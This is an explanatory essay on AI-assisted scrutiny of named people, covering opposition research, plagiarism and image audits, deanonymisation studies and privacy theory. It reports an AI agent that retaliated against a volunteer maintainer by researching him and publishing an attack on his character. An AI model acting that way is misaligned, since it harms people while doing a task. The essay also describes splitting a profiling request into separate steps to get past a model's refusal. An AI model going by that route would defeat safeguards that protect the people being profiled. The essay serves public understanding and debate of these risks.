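# AI-assisted scrutiny of named people and when assistants should help

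## What it means to audit a named person with AI

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can search the web, read long documents and work through a task with little supervision. Some people now use them to go through everything a particular person has written, said or done and list what is wrong with it. Political campaigns have long paid for similar work, called opposition research, to find damaging facts about a rival. Cicero reportedly collected such material in the first century BC. Today anyone with a subscription can order a search like this, and AI companies have to decide which of these requests their assistants should carry out.

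In a hypothetical case, a wealthy donor asks an assistant to find all 80 papers that a university president has published and check each one for plagiarism. The papers are public. Plagiarism is a real offence, and the president's university expels students for it. The donor gives no reason for the request and asks about nobody else.

This is a targeted audit, a search for faults in the writings, records or past of a person or institution chosen in advance. The donor is the requester, the person or body that asks the assistant for the audit, and the president is the target.

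### The steps of an audit

An audit begins with the choice of a target. A person usually makes that choice, as the donor did in picking the president before opening the assistant, but software can prompt it. In August 2026 the news site Semafor ran recent guest columns from major newspapers through Pangram, a program that estimates how much of a text is AI-written. Pangram rated a column by Dartmouth College's provost, Santiago Schnell, as entirely AI-written. The student newspaper then checked Schnell alone, running his other writings from 2026 through the same program, and got a median estimate of 96%, according to The Dartmouth's *Op-eds, academic articles by Provost Santiago Schnell flagged as ‘AI-written’* (2026). Schnell said that AI made the writing process more efficient and did not replace personal judgment or authorship.

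The next step is to collect material. For the president, this means a list of publications, copies of the papers and perhaps the dissertation, but an assistant can collect much more. In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent (a program in which a language model chooses its own next actions) that starts from a full name and an affiliation. The agent writes search queries, scores each result for relevance and novelty, and reads the promising pages and images. It adds, corrects or deletes entries in a file of facts, and uses gaps in the file to guide its next queries.

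Someone then has to establish that the material belongs to the target. Two scholars may share a name, and an audit that confuses them will attribute one scholar's faults to the other. Pseudonymous accounts are harder to attribute. Deanonymisation means working out who is behind an anonymous or pseudonymous account or text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents can do in minutes what could take a dedicated investigator hours. Deanonymisation hardly matters for 80 signed papers, but it would matter a great deal if the donor also wanted the president's anonymous posts.

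Different kinds of fault require different searches. Plagiarism checkers compare a text with billions of web pages and articles and mark the overlaps. Language models have also become fairly good at finding mistakes in reasoning. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 known errors in 26 mathematics and computer science papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. The donor asked only about plagiarism, but the same assistant could search the same 80 papers for wrong statistics, duplicated images and AI-written passages. Searching for more kinds of fault makes it more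 likely that the assistant will find one.

Someone still has to check the findings, because a flag is only a reason to look. The historian Katherine Pickering Antonova says in The Markup's *Plagiarism Detection Tools Offer a False Sense of Accuracy* that the software is "just flagging matching text". When The Markup's reporters ran a political science paper through Grammarly's checker, it matched the words "The estimated coefficients and standard errors from the" to an article about diabetes in Bali. An assistant can do part of the checking by opening the earlier source, looking for quotation marks or a citation, and seeing whether the phrase is a stock one. Deciding whether the remaining matches amount to plagiarism requires a judgement about the field's norms. Paulson (2026), in *Plagiarism in the age of AI*, calls plagiarism tricky to pin down and thinks this makes it a convenient tool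 for easing people out of their posts.

Precision and recall measure how well an audit has done. Suppose a careful panel of scholars would find ten plagiarised passages in the 80 papers, and the assistant reports 40 passages, including eight of those ten. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real, here 8 out of 40, or 20%. Recall is the share of real faults that the audit reports, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. An audit can score well on one and badly on the other. Litvak's 71 out of 100 measures recall. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the precision of those systems on the same papers is unknown.

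Even with a perfectly accurate list, the donor would not know whether the president is unusual. That depends on the base rate, which is how common a fault is among comparable people, including those nobody has checked. To estimate it, the donor would need a comparison group of similar people checked by the same method, such as 20 other university presidents from the same discipline. If they also average ten plagiarised passages per 80 papers, the president has still broken the rule, but about as often as the others. Punishing only the president would then be selective enforcement, which means applying a real rule to chosen people but not to others who break it.

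Finally, someone publishes the findings or acts on them. The donor might write privately to the trustees, withhold a gift or hand the file to a newspaper, and an assistant can draft the letter or the article. Campaign software already combines the steps. *How a Startup is Using AI to Streamline Opposition Research*, in Campaigns & Elections, describes Civly, a research platform that can spot an opponent's social media post and produce a script for an attack ad within minutes.

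In one case an AI agent collected information about a person and published it with little or no human direction. In February 2026 an agent named MJ Rathbun offered a code change to Matplotlib, a popular Python charting library, and the volunteer maintainer Scott Shambaugh turned it down. The agent then researched Shambaugh's background and published an attack on the maintainer's character, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. Willison (2026) adds that the agent replied to the rejection with a link to the post. Days later, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh could not say whether a person had told the agent to do this. About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side.

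### Screening, background checks and supplied documents

Screening applies one method to a whole field, or to a random sample of it, without targeting a particular person. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for published papers. Experts confirmed 83.2% of the 316 findings they examined, and the developers then ran the checker on 2,500 randomly sampled machine learning papers. Some Chinese universities bar students from defending a thesis if a detector rates too much of it as AI-generated, according to People's Daily's *As Chinese universities use AI detectors to screen theses, questions arise* (2026). Such screening may be inaccurate, but it yields a base rate and singles nobody out.

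An audit that covers everyone can still serve somebody's ends. Kaurov and Oreskes, in *AI will soon be able to audit all published research*, expect AI to make it possible to audit the entire scholarly record, and they name a government watchdog, a think tank, an anti-science group and a corporation among those who might do it. A borderline case is the plagiarism review of all current MIT faculty that the investor Bill Ackman announced, as The Markup reports. It would have treated every professor there alike but singled out one institution in advance.

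A targeted audit is also more open-ended than an ordinary background check. An employer who confirms a degree or a landlord who looks up a credit record asks the same questions about every applicant, and the applicant usually knows about the check. Someone requesting a targeted audit can keep asking new questions until something turns up.

A journal editor who uploads a manuscript and asks for its errors is asking about a document, and the assistant doesn't collect or examine the author's other work. But if the donor downloads the 80 papers and uploads them one at a time with the name removed, the donor is still running a targeted audit, even though each request looks just like the editor's. Chen and colleagues saw something similar when they asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to profile people. The model refused every time in its ready-made research mode, but about 3% of the time when their agent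 gave it the same work in separate steps.

### The fall in cost

Private investigators and campaign researchers already have all the skills an audit requires, but AI makes it cheaper to use those skills on each additional person.

Campaigns & Elections reports that compiling opposition research is often "weekslong" work, and Dan Barkhuff, the founder of Civly, says AI does it in "minutes, not days". Barkhuff is selling the product, so his claim calls for some skepticism, but Civly's competitors also automate this work. *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (Schneier, 2025) mentions one, RivalMind AI, which automatically produces dossiers on candidates.

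Chen and colleagues tested their agent on 30 computer scientists who had agreed to take part. Using Google and OpenAI models that newer ones have since overtaken, it gathered an average of 70 to 101 facts per person in 5 to 21 minutes, and 79% to 93% of the facts were accurate. A profile made with Gemini 2.5 Pro cost less than $3. Human experts spent about 18 minutes on each person and found 15 facts, all of them correct. The agent therefore found several times as many facts in roughly the same time, without an expert's wages, but the experiment does not show that it cut days of work to minutes.

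An assistant probably saves more time when there is a lot to read. A careful reader who spent half a day on each of the president's papers would need 40 working days, whereas an assistant can get through a paper in minutes and work on many at once. Checking the assistant's findings has not sped up as much. If it returns 40 suspicious passages and a scholar needs 15 minutes for each, checking them takes ten hours of skilled work, which the donor is not obliged to pay for.

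Practical obscurity is the protection people have when facts about them are public but scattered and expensive to collect. Lermen and colleagues, writing about anonymous accounts, note that the manual effort of skilled investigators was once "reserved for high-value targets". In their view, AI removes this protection mainly by making the work cheaper, since a skilled investigator would recognise the same clues. Investigating a university president was always worth a week of an expert's time to somebody, but investigating a school librarian or a volunteer programmer was not. At $3 each, a requester could profile a thousand such people for $3,000.

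### What the dispute turns on

Small changes to the donor's request would change how most people react to it. Suppose first that the target is a student who is not a public figure. The president runs an institution and can respond through lawyers and a press office. The student has no power to be held accountable for, and an accusation may be the first thing a future employer finds. Yet students already face more checking than presidents do. The Markup reports that at many colleges the software scans every assignment by default, while professors mostly escape it. An outsider's audit of one student would add a search that the college did not order, and the results may never go through its disciplinary procedure.

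Who requests the audit matters as much. A journalist normally has an editor and will ask the president for a reply before publishing. A political rival wants the damaging parts of the record and has no reason to report the rest. American Bridge 21st Century, a Democratic research group, now lets campaign staff connect chatbots to its files on Republican candidates, and warns that chatbots without such files "hallucinate, misunderstand context". A former partner may care much less about plagiarism than about where the target now lives. A government can punish people for what it finds, and it can choose to audit its critics.

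People can also request an audit of themselves. Times Higher Education reports that rising German politicians have hired a well-known plagiarism hunter to check their own university theses privately. Hardly anyone would object to this, although the search is the same as the donor's. This suggests that objections to the donor's request are more about consent and how the findings are used than about the search.

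The kind of material being audited also matters. Scholars publish papers for others to examine, whereas old posts were written for a smaller audience, often when the person was young. A collection of posts can also reveal things that no single post contains. The agent that Chen and colleagues built worked out one volunteer's weekly commute, family home location and rough level of wealth from the times and location tags on their social media posts and from posts about meals at expensive restaurants. Home records, such as a property register, seldom reveal a fault and mostly help someone find the person. Putting them online could turn an audit into doxxing, the publication of someone's identity, address or other personal details without consent, usually so that others can act against them.

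People who have thought about requests like the donor's tend towards one of four positions.

- Help: the assistant should carry out the audit, because the material is public and scrutiny of it exposes real wrongdoing.
- Refuse: the assistant should not compile a file of faults on a named person, because the file can do harm that nobody can later undo.
- Object to one-sided checking: the assistant should not hold one chosen person to a rule unless it checks comparable people in the same way.
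- Help under conditions: the assistant should do the audit if the request passes certain tests, which might concern the target's public role, the kind of material and the checking of the findings.

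## The case for helping expose wrongdoing by named people

The president in the example published 80 papers for anyone to read. A trustee, a rival scholar or a student could check them for plagiarism without asking permission and publish the findings. People who think the assistant should help the donor see no reason to take away that freedom when software does the reading.

They also doubt that the university would check the papers itself. An inquiry into its own president is expensive and embarrassing, and the staff who run it may report to the president. Similarly, in Johnson (2024), *32-year-old blogger’s research forces Harvard Medical School affiliate to retract 6 papers*, Ivan Oransky, co-founder of the blog Retraction Watch, says most academics and publishers are "uninterested" in correcting the scientific record. A political rival or an angry donor has the opposite incentive, and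 may pay for weeks of reading that others don't want to do.

A hostile requester can still be right. Suppose the donor's real motive is anger over an admissions decision, and the assistant finds ten copied passages. The president still copied them, and the people who wrote them have the same complaint whatever the donor's motive.

Motive matters more when others have to take the accuser's word. A former colleague who claims to remember the president inventing data may be lying out of spite, and outsiders can't easily tell. But a donor who finds a copied passage can print it next to the original for readers to compare. So the claim that motive does not affect truth is most useful when anyone can inspect the evidence, as with plagiarism, duplicated images, votes and court judgments, and much less useful for testimony.

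### How opposition research works

Political parties already investigate each other's candidates. Their researchers compile a file, often called a research book, on an opponent's votes, court cases, property, business interests, campaign finances and old statements, and they also record new statements. In *ICYMI* (2024), published by the Democratic group American Bridge 21st Century, the group's president, Pat Dennis, describes staff who follow Republican candidates and record what they say, in races from the presidency down to state legislatures.

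A research book is meant as a starting point for further checking. In 2022, the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect Democrats to the House of Representatives, spent about a month researching George Santos, a Republican candidate. The DCCC's *George Santos (NY-03) Research Report* (2022) tells readers on its opening page to verify every claim against the original documents before using it.

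Campaigns also investigate their own candidates. They commission a "vulnerability study" to find anything an opponent might use, so that the candidate can prepare an answer or decide not to run.

Both parties now use AI for parts of this work. A survey of campaign professionals in the newsletter Anchor Change found that 65% used AI for research, although that covers much more than looking for a rival's faults. *Winning with AI in 2026*, by the campaign firm WinRedTex, describes giving language models thousands of pages of city council minutes, school board agendas and legislative journals, then asking about a particular candidate. This is marketing, but the task suits a language model well, and few local campaigns could pay someone to read years of school board papers. Campaigns & Elections reports that the research startup Civly collects property and criminal records, campaign finance data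 and social media histories.

American Bridge opened its files to the public in January 2026 and provided an AI tool to search them. The first release covered 37 candidates, all Republicans. Politico's *How a Democratic heavyweight is using AI in the midterms* (2026) explains that the tool searches only the group's own database and links its answers to news articles, videos and public records. The group also had a legal reason to publish. American Bridge is a super PAC, a type of political committee that may not coordinate directly with campaigns, but a campaign can freely use research already on a public website.

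### What researchers missed about George Santos

In November 2022, voters in a district covering parts of Queens and Long Island elected George Santos, a Republican, to the House. About six weeks later, the New York Times reported that Citigroup and Goldman Sachs had no record of employing him and that Baruch College could find no record of his degree (Political Wire, 2022). Santos then admitted to "embellishing" his résumé.

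Two teams of researchers had investigated Santos before the election. Fandos reports in *Santos' lies were known to some well-connected Republicans* that Santos let his campaign hire a firm for a vulnerability study in late 2021. The firm found fraudulent degrees, several evictions and a suspended driver's licence. It also found that he had worked for Harbor City Capital, a company that federal regulators had accused of running a Ponzi scheme. Some people working for the campaign urged him to drop out. He disputed the findings and stayed in the race, and members of the campaign team quit.

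The DCCC's researchers produced their 87-page file the following summer. They too found the evictions and the Harbor City connection. They noticed that the tax authorities had no registration for an animal charity Santos claimed to have founded, and that his financial disclosures did not explain where he got the hundreds of thousands of dollars he had lent his campaign. But they missed the false degrees, which the other team had found months earlier. They also noted that someone should check whether Santos had a criminal record.

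The DCCC then repeated part of the invented biography. Its public memo that August, *The Case Against George Santos* (Betre, 2022), called Santos a "flat-out liar" but also described him as an investment banker with experience managing financial assets, who should have known how to file a disclosure form.

Catching Santos's biggest lies would not have taken much skill. For Mintz Group's *Catching Santos* (2023), professional investigators ranked ten investigative steps by difficulty, from a Google search at 1 to finding and interviewing sources at 10. Contacting former employers or schools, which would have exposed those lies, ranked 4. His use of a stolen chequebook in Brazil was harder to discover, because hiring a researcher in another country ranked 8.

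An AI assistant would have helped with some of this work, such as listing every checkable claim in the biography and comparing the campaign loans with the disclosure forms. It could not have found Goldman Sachs's personnel records on the web, so somebody would still have had to call the company. But the DCCC's team was preparing similar books on dozens of candidates, and it could have spent the hours saved on reading making those calls. The Santos case is therefore a strong argument for scrutinizing candidates more closely and a somewhat weaker one for using AI to do it.

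The Santos case also shows that a finding achieves little if nobody publishes it. The campaign's own researchers knew about his false degrees a year before the election, but Santos had made his staff sign nondisclosure agreements. Some Republicans who had doubts expected the Democrats to expose him. Robert Zimmerman, the Democratic nominee, told The Daily Beast he had ten and a half weeks between winning the nomination and the election. He spent his money on advertising and canvassing instead of more research. When his campaign took its leads to reporters, most said they had no staff, time or money to follow them up. One small weekly, The North Shore Leader, did call Santos a fake.

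Voters could have known about the résumé before Santos faced any consequences, which came after he had taken office. In November 2023 the House Ethics Committee's *In the Matter of Allegations Relating to Representative George Santos* (2023) recorded a unanimous vote to send the Justice Department evidence that he had caused his campaign to file false reports and had spent campaign funds on himself. He left the House that December. According to the Wikipedia article *George Santos*, he was later convicted of wire fraud and aggravated identity theft and received an 87-month sentence, since commuted.

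### Romanian doctorates

The Romanian journalist Emilia Șercan had more success with public documents, most of which were in a library. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Uncovering a Plagiarism Scandal Among the Romanian Elite* describes her work. Șercan heard on the news that a minister with a doctorate was about to become interim prime minister, and wondered whether he could really have written a thesis. Romanian universities must send a copy of every doctoral thesis to the National Library, so she went there and read his.

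The minister's thesis had no introduction or conclusion. Its first footnote was "op. cit.", which refers back to a work already cited, although nothing had been cited yet. Within two hours Șercan had found about 40 copied pages, some of them from his supervisor's work. The minister called her story a "media lynching". The national agency that oversees degrees later ruled that he had plagiarised the thesis and recommended withdrawing it.

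Over seven years Șercan investigated the theses of around 50 people, including ministers, generals, police chiefs, judges and university rectors. She looked for officials whose jobs could hardly have left time for a doctorate. She then checked footnotes and bibliographies, looked for sudden changes of font, and searched for suspicious passages with Google and the plagiarism checker Turnitin. Some cases were obvious from the first page, but others took months, especially when the author had copied from books that were not online. An assistant could now do much of the searching far faster, but it would have the same trouble with those books.

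Șercan also let readers check her work. She reported that 42 of the 138 pages of a thesis by Nicolae Ciucă, then prime minister, contained copied material, and she published the matching passages in colour. Ciucă denied the accusation and said he had followed the rules of the time. Romanian courts dismissed three other plagiarism complaints against him on technical grounds, without settling whether he had copied.

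Romanian institutions had approved these theses, and some began checking only after Șercan published. She says the National Intelligence Agency found that as many as half of the staff doctorates it examined were plagiarised. Officials with doctorates could claim higher pay and promotion, so the public had been paying some of them extra for plagiarised theses.

Other officials tried to stop Șercan. They closed access to dissertations at the National Library, so she had to file requests for electronic copies. She received death threats, and someone leaked decades-old private photographs of her. A court gave two officials suspended prison sentences for organising threats. Nobody has sued her. She attributes this to being careful, saying that a single mistake would ruin everything.

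### Image checks at Dana-Farber

Sholto David, a biologist in Wales, was between jobs when he started searching cancer papers for suspicious images. He worked by eye and with Imagetwin, an AI-based tool (Anchorage Daily News, 2024). When he found a researcher with questionable papers, he moved on to that researcher's frequent co-authors. This led him to the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, a Harvard affiliate in Boston, and he then looked up papers by its leaders.

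Imagetwin compares the images in a paper with one another and with millions of published ones. Western blots are images that show which proteins are in a sample, and a typical fault in cell biology is for the same band in a blot to appear as the result of two different experiments. The software flags the resemblance, and a person judges whether it is a real duplication.

*Dana-Farberications at Harvard University* (David, 2024), published on January 2, presented suspicious images from more than 30 papers by four senior scientists, including the chief executive and chief operating officer of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute. Anonymous commenters on PubPeer, a site for public criticism of papers, had already pointed out many of the problems. They had been marking up two of the scientists' work for about ten years, and David credited them.

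Within three weeks, Dana-Farber said it was asking journals to retract six papers and correct 31 more, and that it had already been looking into some of the problems. Its research integrity officer, Barrett Rollins, said the institute had acted promptly in 97% of the cases David raised. Rollins is also listed as a co-author of two of the papers in David's post. This shows how hard it can be for an institution to find someone on its senior staff with no stake in the result, though it does not mean that Rollins made the disputed images or handled the complaints badly.

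In April 2024 David sued under the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the US government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. Dana-Farber settled in December 2025 for $15 million, according to the Department of Justice's *Dana-Farber Cancer Institute Agrees to Pay $15M to Settle Fraud Allegations*. The institute admitted that research funded by six federal grants had led to 14 publications with misrepresented or duplicated images and data, and that a supervising researcher had not exercised enough oversight. It also admitted that another researcher had won four grants with applications that discussed a flawed article without disclosing the flaws. The settlement did not determine liability for fraud.

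David received $2,625,000, and he had written about the scientists with open contempt, comparing two of them to Ken and Barbie. A reader could reasonably suspect that he enjoyed exposing them, and by the time of the lawsuit he stood to gain from it. Whatever his motives, the images were duplicated, and the institute eventually admitted this for some of them.

Eugenie Reich, one of David's lawyers, told Retraction Watch that most of the evidence had been "in plain sight for a long time" (*Dana-Farber settles suit alleging image manipulation for $15 million*, 2025). David's contribution was to bring it together. AI assistants make this kind of work easier. Such collecting also erodes a private person's practical obscurity, but here it recovered money for cancer research.

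The software contributed less to this outcome than it might seem. David says only that Imagetwin "sometimes" helped with his comments, and much of the earlier checking was by eye. The microbiologist Elisabeth Bik, who has found image problems for over a decade, now uses similar tools but says they tend to raise false alarms on low-contrast images from older papers. In Times Higher Education's *New tools help detect fraudulent images in scientific papers* (2026), the computer scientist Jinjin Gu says a detector's result should not be the only basis for accusing someone of misconduct.

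### Who can afford to investigate

Wealthy people and large organisations can already hire investigators such as Mintz Group, which does thousands of background checks a year. If assistants refused to audit named people, the donor in the example could pay a firm to read the 80 papers, while a graduate student who suspected the president of copying would have to read them alone. Supporters of helping conclude that refusal would protect prominent people mainly from critics who cannot afford investigators.

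Activists on both sides of American politics make this argument. Jon Schweppe of the conservative American Principles Project says in the Washington Examiner's *How AI can help take down the academic industrial complex* that someone "without resources, or even without expertise" could use AI to find weaknesses in the arguments of more prestigious people. Dennis said at the launch of the American Bridge 21st Century files that opposition research "can't only be the tool of the professional political consultant". Schweppe hopes to discredit left-wing academics and Dennis hopes to defeat Republicans, so each would presumably be less supportive of the other side doing the same.

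The Santos race shows that whether anyone investigates a candidate can depend on money. In 2020 the Democratic incumbent, Tom Suozzi, got a quote for opposition research on Santos, decided not to pay for it, and won easily. Two years later, many people assumed that any damaging facts would have come out in that first campaign.

A refusal by one AI company could also affect the parties unequally, even if the company didn't intend it. In the Anchor Change survey, 82% of Democratic campaign professionals used Claude, compared with 58% of Republicans, while 74% of Republicans and 43% of Democrats used ChatGPT. If only Anthropic, which makes Claude, refused to do opposition research, it would inconvenience more Democrats than Republicans. If only OpenAI refused, it would inconvenience more Republicans.

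Equal access to AI audits does not make the targets equally powerful. Cheap audits help a student investigate a university president, but they also help the president's allies investigate the student. A rich requester who could once afford to investigate ten critics can now investigate a thousand. The argument that cheap audits promote equality is strongest when the requester has less power than the target, and weak when the requester is a rich donor who could have paid for the work anyway.

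### When one side's findings mislead

An adversary who publishes only true statements can still mislead. The donor might announce ten copied passages and leave out that 74 of the 80 papers were clean. American Bridge promises "fact-driven weapons" against Republicans and has no reason to include facts in their favour. Adversaries also choose the most damaging facts, which may not be the most important. An essay in the New York Times argues that Democrats had the outline of the Santos story but, for understandable reasons, emphasised a different one. Their memo gave far more space to his views on abortion and the January 6 attack on the Capitol than to the gaps in his life story. The Democratic strategist Joe Trippi expects AI to "amplify the most powerful negative attacks", according to AlterNet's *Political operatives are weaponizing a new tool that could reshape elections forever*.

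One reader objected to David's post, estimating that one of the scientists had published about 300 papers containing some 6,000 image panels. Thirty faulty panels would then be an error rate of 0.5%, which the reader considered normal human error. Others replied that copying and pasting a band is not an accident, that many of the 300 papers contain no such images, and that outsiders can spot only the errors that leave a visible duplicate. Their argument about copied bands was stronger, but the reader was right that a list of faults means little without a total to compare it with, which the post had not given.

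Supporters of helping reply that other people can supply what an adversary leaves out. A rival campaign can publish the rest of the record, a newspaper can ask the target for a reply, and a court can test the evidence. This often works for prominent targets, even when the claim is invented. In November 2025 Mike Collins, a Republican candidate for the Senate in Georgia, released a deepfake in which the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff appeared to say he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Ossoff's campaign denounced the ad, and Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that he had never said it. The Dana-Farber case got a slower and more thorough review. David's original complaint covered 95 studies, and the institute's admissions concerned 15 publications. The smaller number doesn't clear the other 80, since parties settle for many reasons, but the review gave the public a more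 careful account than the blog post had.

Each of these corrections depends on time and money. The Dana-Farber settlement took 20 months, which lawyers in the field considered fast. An accusation that appears a week before an election may sway voters before anyone has checked it. The newsrooms that lacked the staff to investigate Santos would also lack the staff to investigate a false charge against a candidate. If AI produces many more accusations and nobody hires more reporters, reporters will properly check a smaller share of them.

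People without a platform have the least chance of getting errors about them corrected. David's post gave the full author list of each paper and commented on several former trainees by name. Some of the people listed probably had nothing to do with the disputed images, and unlike Dana-Farber, they had no spokesperson to say so. The government was more careful in its settlement, which referred only to "Researcher 1" and "Researcher 2". Scott Shambaugh, the programmer whom an AI agent attacked online, could answer on his own blog and the press covered his story, but even he did not persuade every commenter.

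Supporters could respond to this problem by defending audits only of people with power. Paul Radu, a Romanian journalist, praises Șercan for focusing on power, "as investigative journalists should". But that limit changes the argument, because a junior researcher's papers are just as public as a director's. If only the director's papers should be audited, being public is not enough to justify an audit.

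## The case for refusing to compile facts about people

People who want assistants to refuse these audits say that collecting facts about a person can do harm that the same facts could not do while they were scattered.

Suppose the target is a school librarian. The county's property register shows her address, and an old local newspaper mentions a drunk-driving arrest in her twenties. She complained about a former head teacher on a forum, and a wedding website names her sister. A few people know each of these things, but probably nobody knows all four. Someone angry about a book in the school library could ask an assistant for everything on her and soon have a page of true, public information showing strangers where she lives, who her family are and what to taunt her with.

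The main argument for refusing is that a wrongful refusal is easier to correct than wrongful help. If the assistant wrongly refuses, the requester can still search by hand or take the question to a journalist. If it wrongly helps, nobody can take back the compiled page once it has spread, and the librarian may not know it exists until strangers start calling. An assistant that can't tell whether it should help should therefore refuse. This argument is strong for the librarian but weaker for someone like George Santos, since voters can't easily undo an election either.

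### Practical obscurity in the Supreme Court

American lawyers took the term "practical obscurity" from a dispute over the FBI's "rap sheets", which list a person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The FBI held rap sheets on more than 24 million people. A CBS News correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press requested those of four members of the Medico family in Pennsylvania. A state commission had said that organised crime figures dominated the family's company, which had allegedly won defence contracts through a corrupt congressman. The FBI released three of the rap sheets after the men had died, but withheld that of Charles Medico, who was still alive. According to the Reporters Committee, the requesters sued in 1979 and waited ten years for a final answer.

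The journalists asked only for what was already on the public record. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to lose, because courts convict people in public. In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for seven of them, called the journalists' view a "cramped notion of personal privacy".

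Stevens saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country and a computerised summary held in one place. If the facts had been freely available, the journalists would not have needed the FBI's copy. Forty-seven states drew the same line, restricting access to summaries of a person's criminal history even though the individual events were public.

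Stevens also thought that people have an interest in others forgetting facts about them. An earlier case concerned summaries of cadets' disciplinary hearings that the Air Force Academy had posted on 40 notice boards. Many readers would have forgotten them since, and the Court had held that a former cadet could still be harmed if colleagues later recognised the case. Computers keep information that people would forget, and the FBI normally kept a rap sheet until its subject turned 80. Some sheets were also wrong or included facts about other people with similar names.

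The journalists' good motives did not help them, because a requester's identity and purpose make no difference under the Freedom of Information Act, which they had used. If reporters could have Medico's file, so could a landlord, an employer or a neighbour with a suspicion. An AI company is in a similar position when it can't check who is typing, because a rule that helps the reporter will often help the neighbour too.

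The ruling supports refusal less than it first appears. It settled when the government must hand over a file it has already compiled, and left private people free to visit courthouses and compile their own. Stevens cited an earlier decision that a state may not punish someone for publishing a dead rape victim's name taken from public records. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by William Brennan, agreed with the result but disliked the blanket rule. He gave the example of a candidate for Congress convicted of tax fraud five years earlier, and thought that anyone who runs for office gives up any interest in hiding such a conviction. A university president is closer to Blackmun's candidate than to the librarian.

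### The objection that public is public

Critics of refusal don't see how it can be wrong to read the property register, the newspaper and the forum together when anyone may read each of them separately. Biographers, historians and reporters collect scattered facts for a living. Obscurity also protects people who don't deserve it, such as the Romanian officials whose copied theses sat unread in the National Library until Emilia Șercan opened them.

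The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum gave the most developed reply in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* (1998). She observed that most theorists had divided life into private and public realms and attached privacy only to the private one, so a violation of privacy in public sounded to them like a contradiction. Yet many people objected to such violations when they encountered them. In 1990 the software firm Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of CD-ROMs with the names, addresses, ages, marital status, estimated incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. Some 30,000 people wrote to protest, and the companies cancelled the product, though their executives still insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy. Nobody had established a principle by which it would have, and within a few years other companies were collecting far more information.

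In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, Nissenbaum (2004) later argued that gathering and passing on information must follow the norms of the setting it comes from. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness expects the doctor to tell a specialist but not the patient's employer. Medicine and law have long had confidentiality rules of this kind (Nissenbaum, 2007). Under contextual integrity, the librarian's complaint is about where the facts went, so it doesn't matter that each of them was public.

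Diamantis's *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* lists five features that describe any flow of information. Changing one can make a flow wrong even if the fact being shared stays the same. The table applies the features to the president and the librarian.

| Feature | The president's papers | The librarian's address |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Academic journals | The county property register |
| Recipient | A donor who wants to check them | Strangers angry about a book |
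| Subject | The president | The librarian |
| Type of information | Scholarly work | Where someone lives |
| Condition on which it is shared | Readers may test and criticise it | People use it for sales, taxes and boundary disputes |

New technology often creates situations without settled norms, for which the theory offers a two-step test. The first step is to find the closest older setting and check whether the new flow of information follows its norms. A flow that departs from them is suspect, but it may pass the second step if it serves the purposes of that setting or wider moral and political values. Checking the president's papers passes the first step. Digging up posts the president wrote at 17 probably fails it, but might pass the second if the posts described paying someone to write the president's coursework.

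Critics doubt that the test gives definite answers. Diamantis cites James Rule, who does not expect different analysts to reach the same conclusion from the same facts, and Michael Birnhack, who thinks the result depends on who is judging. Diamantis adds that in court this vagueness would favour rich companies, which can afford to argue for whichever comparison suits them. An assistant would face the same difficulty with a clever requester, since the donor could call the audit peer review while the president's lawyer called it stalking.

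Contextual integrity answers the critics' puzzle by explaining how readings that are each permitted can be wrong in combination. But it doesn't justify refusing every audit of a named person. The donor's request for a plagiarism check looks acceptable under its test, and anyone who wants the assistant to refuse that too needs a further argument, most likely about what happens after the findings become public.

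### Putting names to anonymous accounts

Many people, including whistleblowers, political dissidents and those who have left abusive partners, write under pseudonyms to protect themselves. Lermen and colleagues tested how much protection a pseudonym still gives.

The researchers needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so that they could check the AI's answers. They found 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They summarised what each user had written, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and gave the description to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users (67%), named the wrong person 25 times and mostly gave no answer for the rest. When it did name someone, it was right 90% of the time. The process cost between $1 and $4 per profile.

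In a separate experiment, researchers worked in the other direction, which is closer to what an auditor would want. They started from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. When set strictly enough that 99% of its matches were right, the system still found 45.1% of the people. An older method, developed to link anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews, found 0.1%, or about one person. That method needs tidy data such as lists of ratings or employers, whereas a language model can work from ordinary comments.

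Real targets would be harder to find than the people in this test, who had linked to their CVs from forum profiles. Someone who does that is not hiding, and has probably mentioned an employer or a city in passing. Deleting the link afterwards does not remove those remarks. A person with a secret account has reason to avoid them, so Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high. In a harder test, they split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match them using only opinions about films. At 99% precision, they matched 2.8% of users. People who had said more were much easier to match. At 90% precision, recall was 3.1% for users with one film in common between the two sets and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

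The researchers also tried the agent on people who had not revealed their identities. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with scientists, 33 of whom had discussed their past research. The agent appeared to identify nine correctly and two wrongly, though the researchers had to judge the matches by hand and could not be certain.

The precision figures come with a further condition. Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment had a Hacker News account to find. A real target may have no secret account, and then any account the assistant names belongs to somebody else. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

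precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

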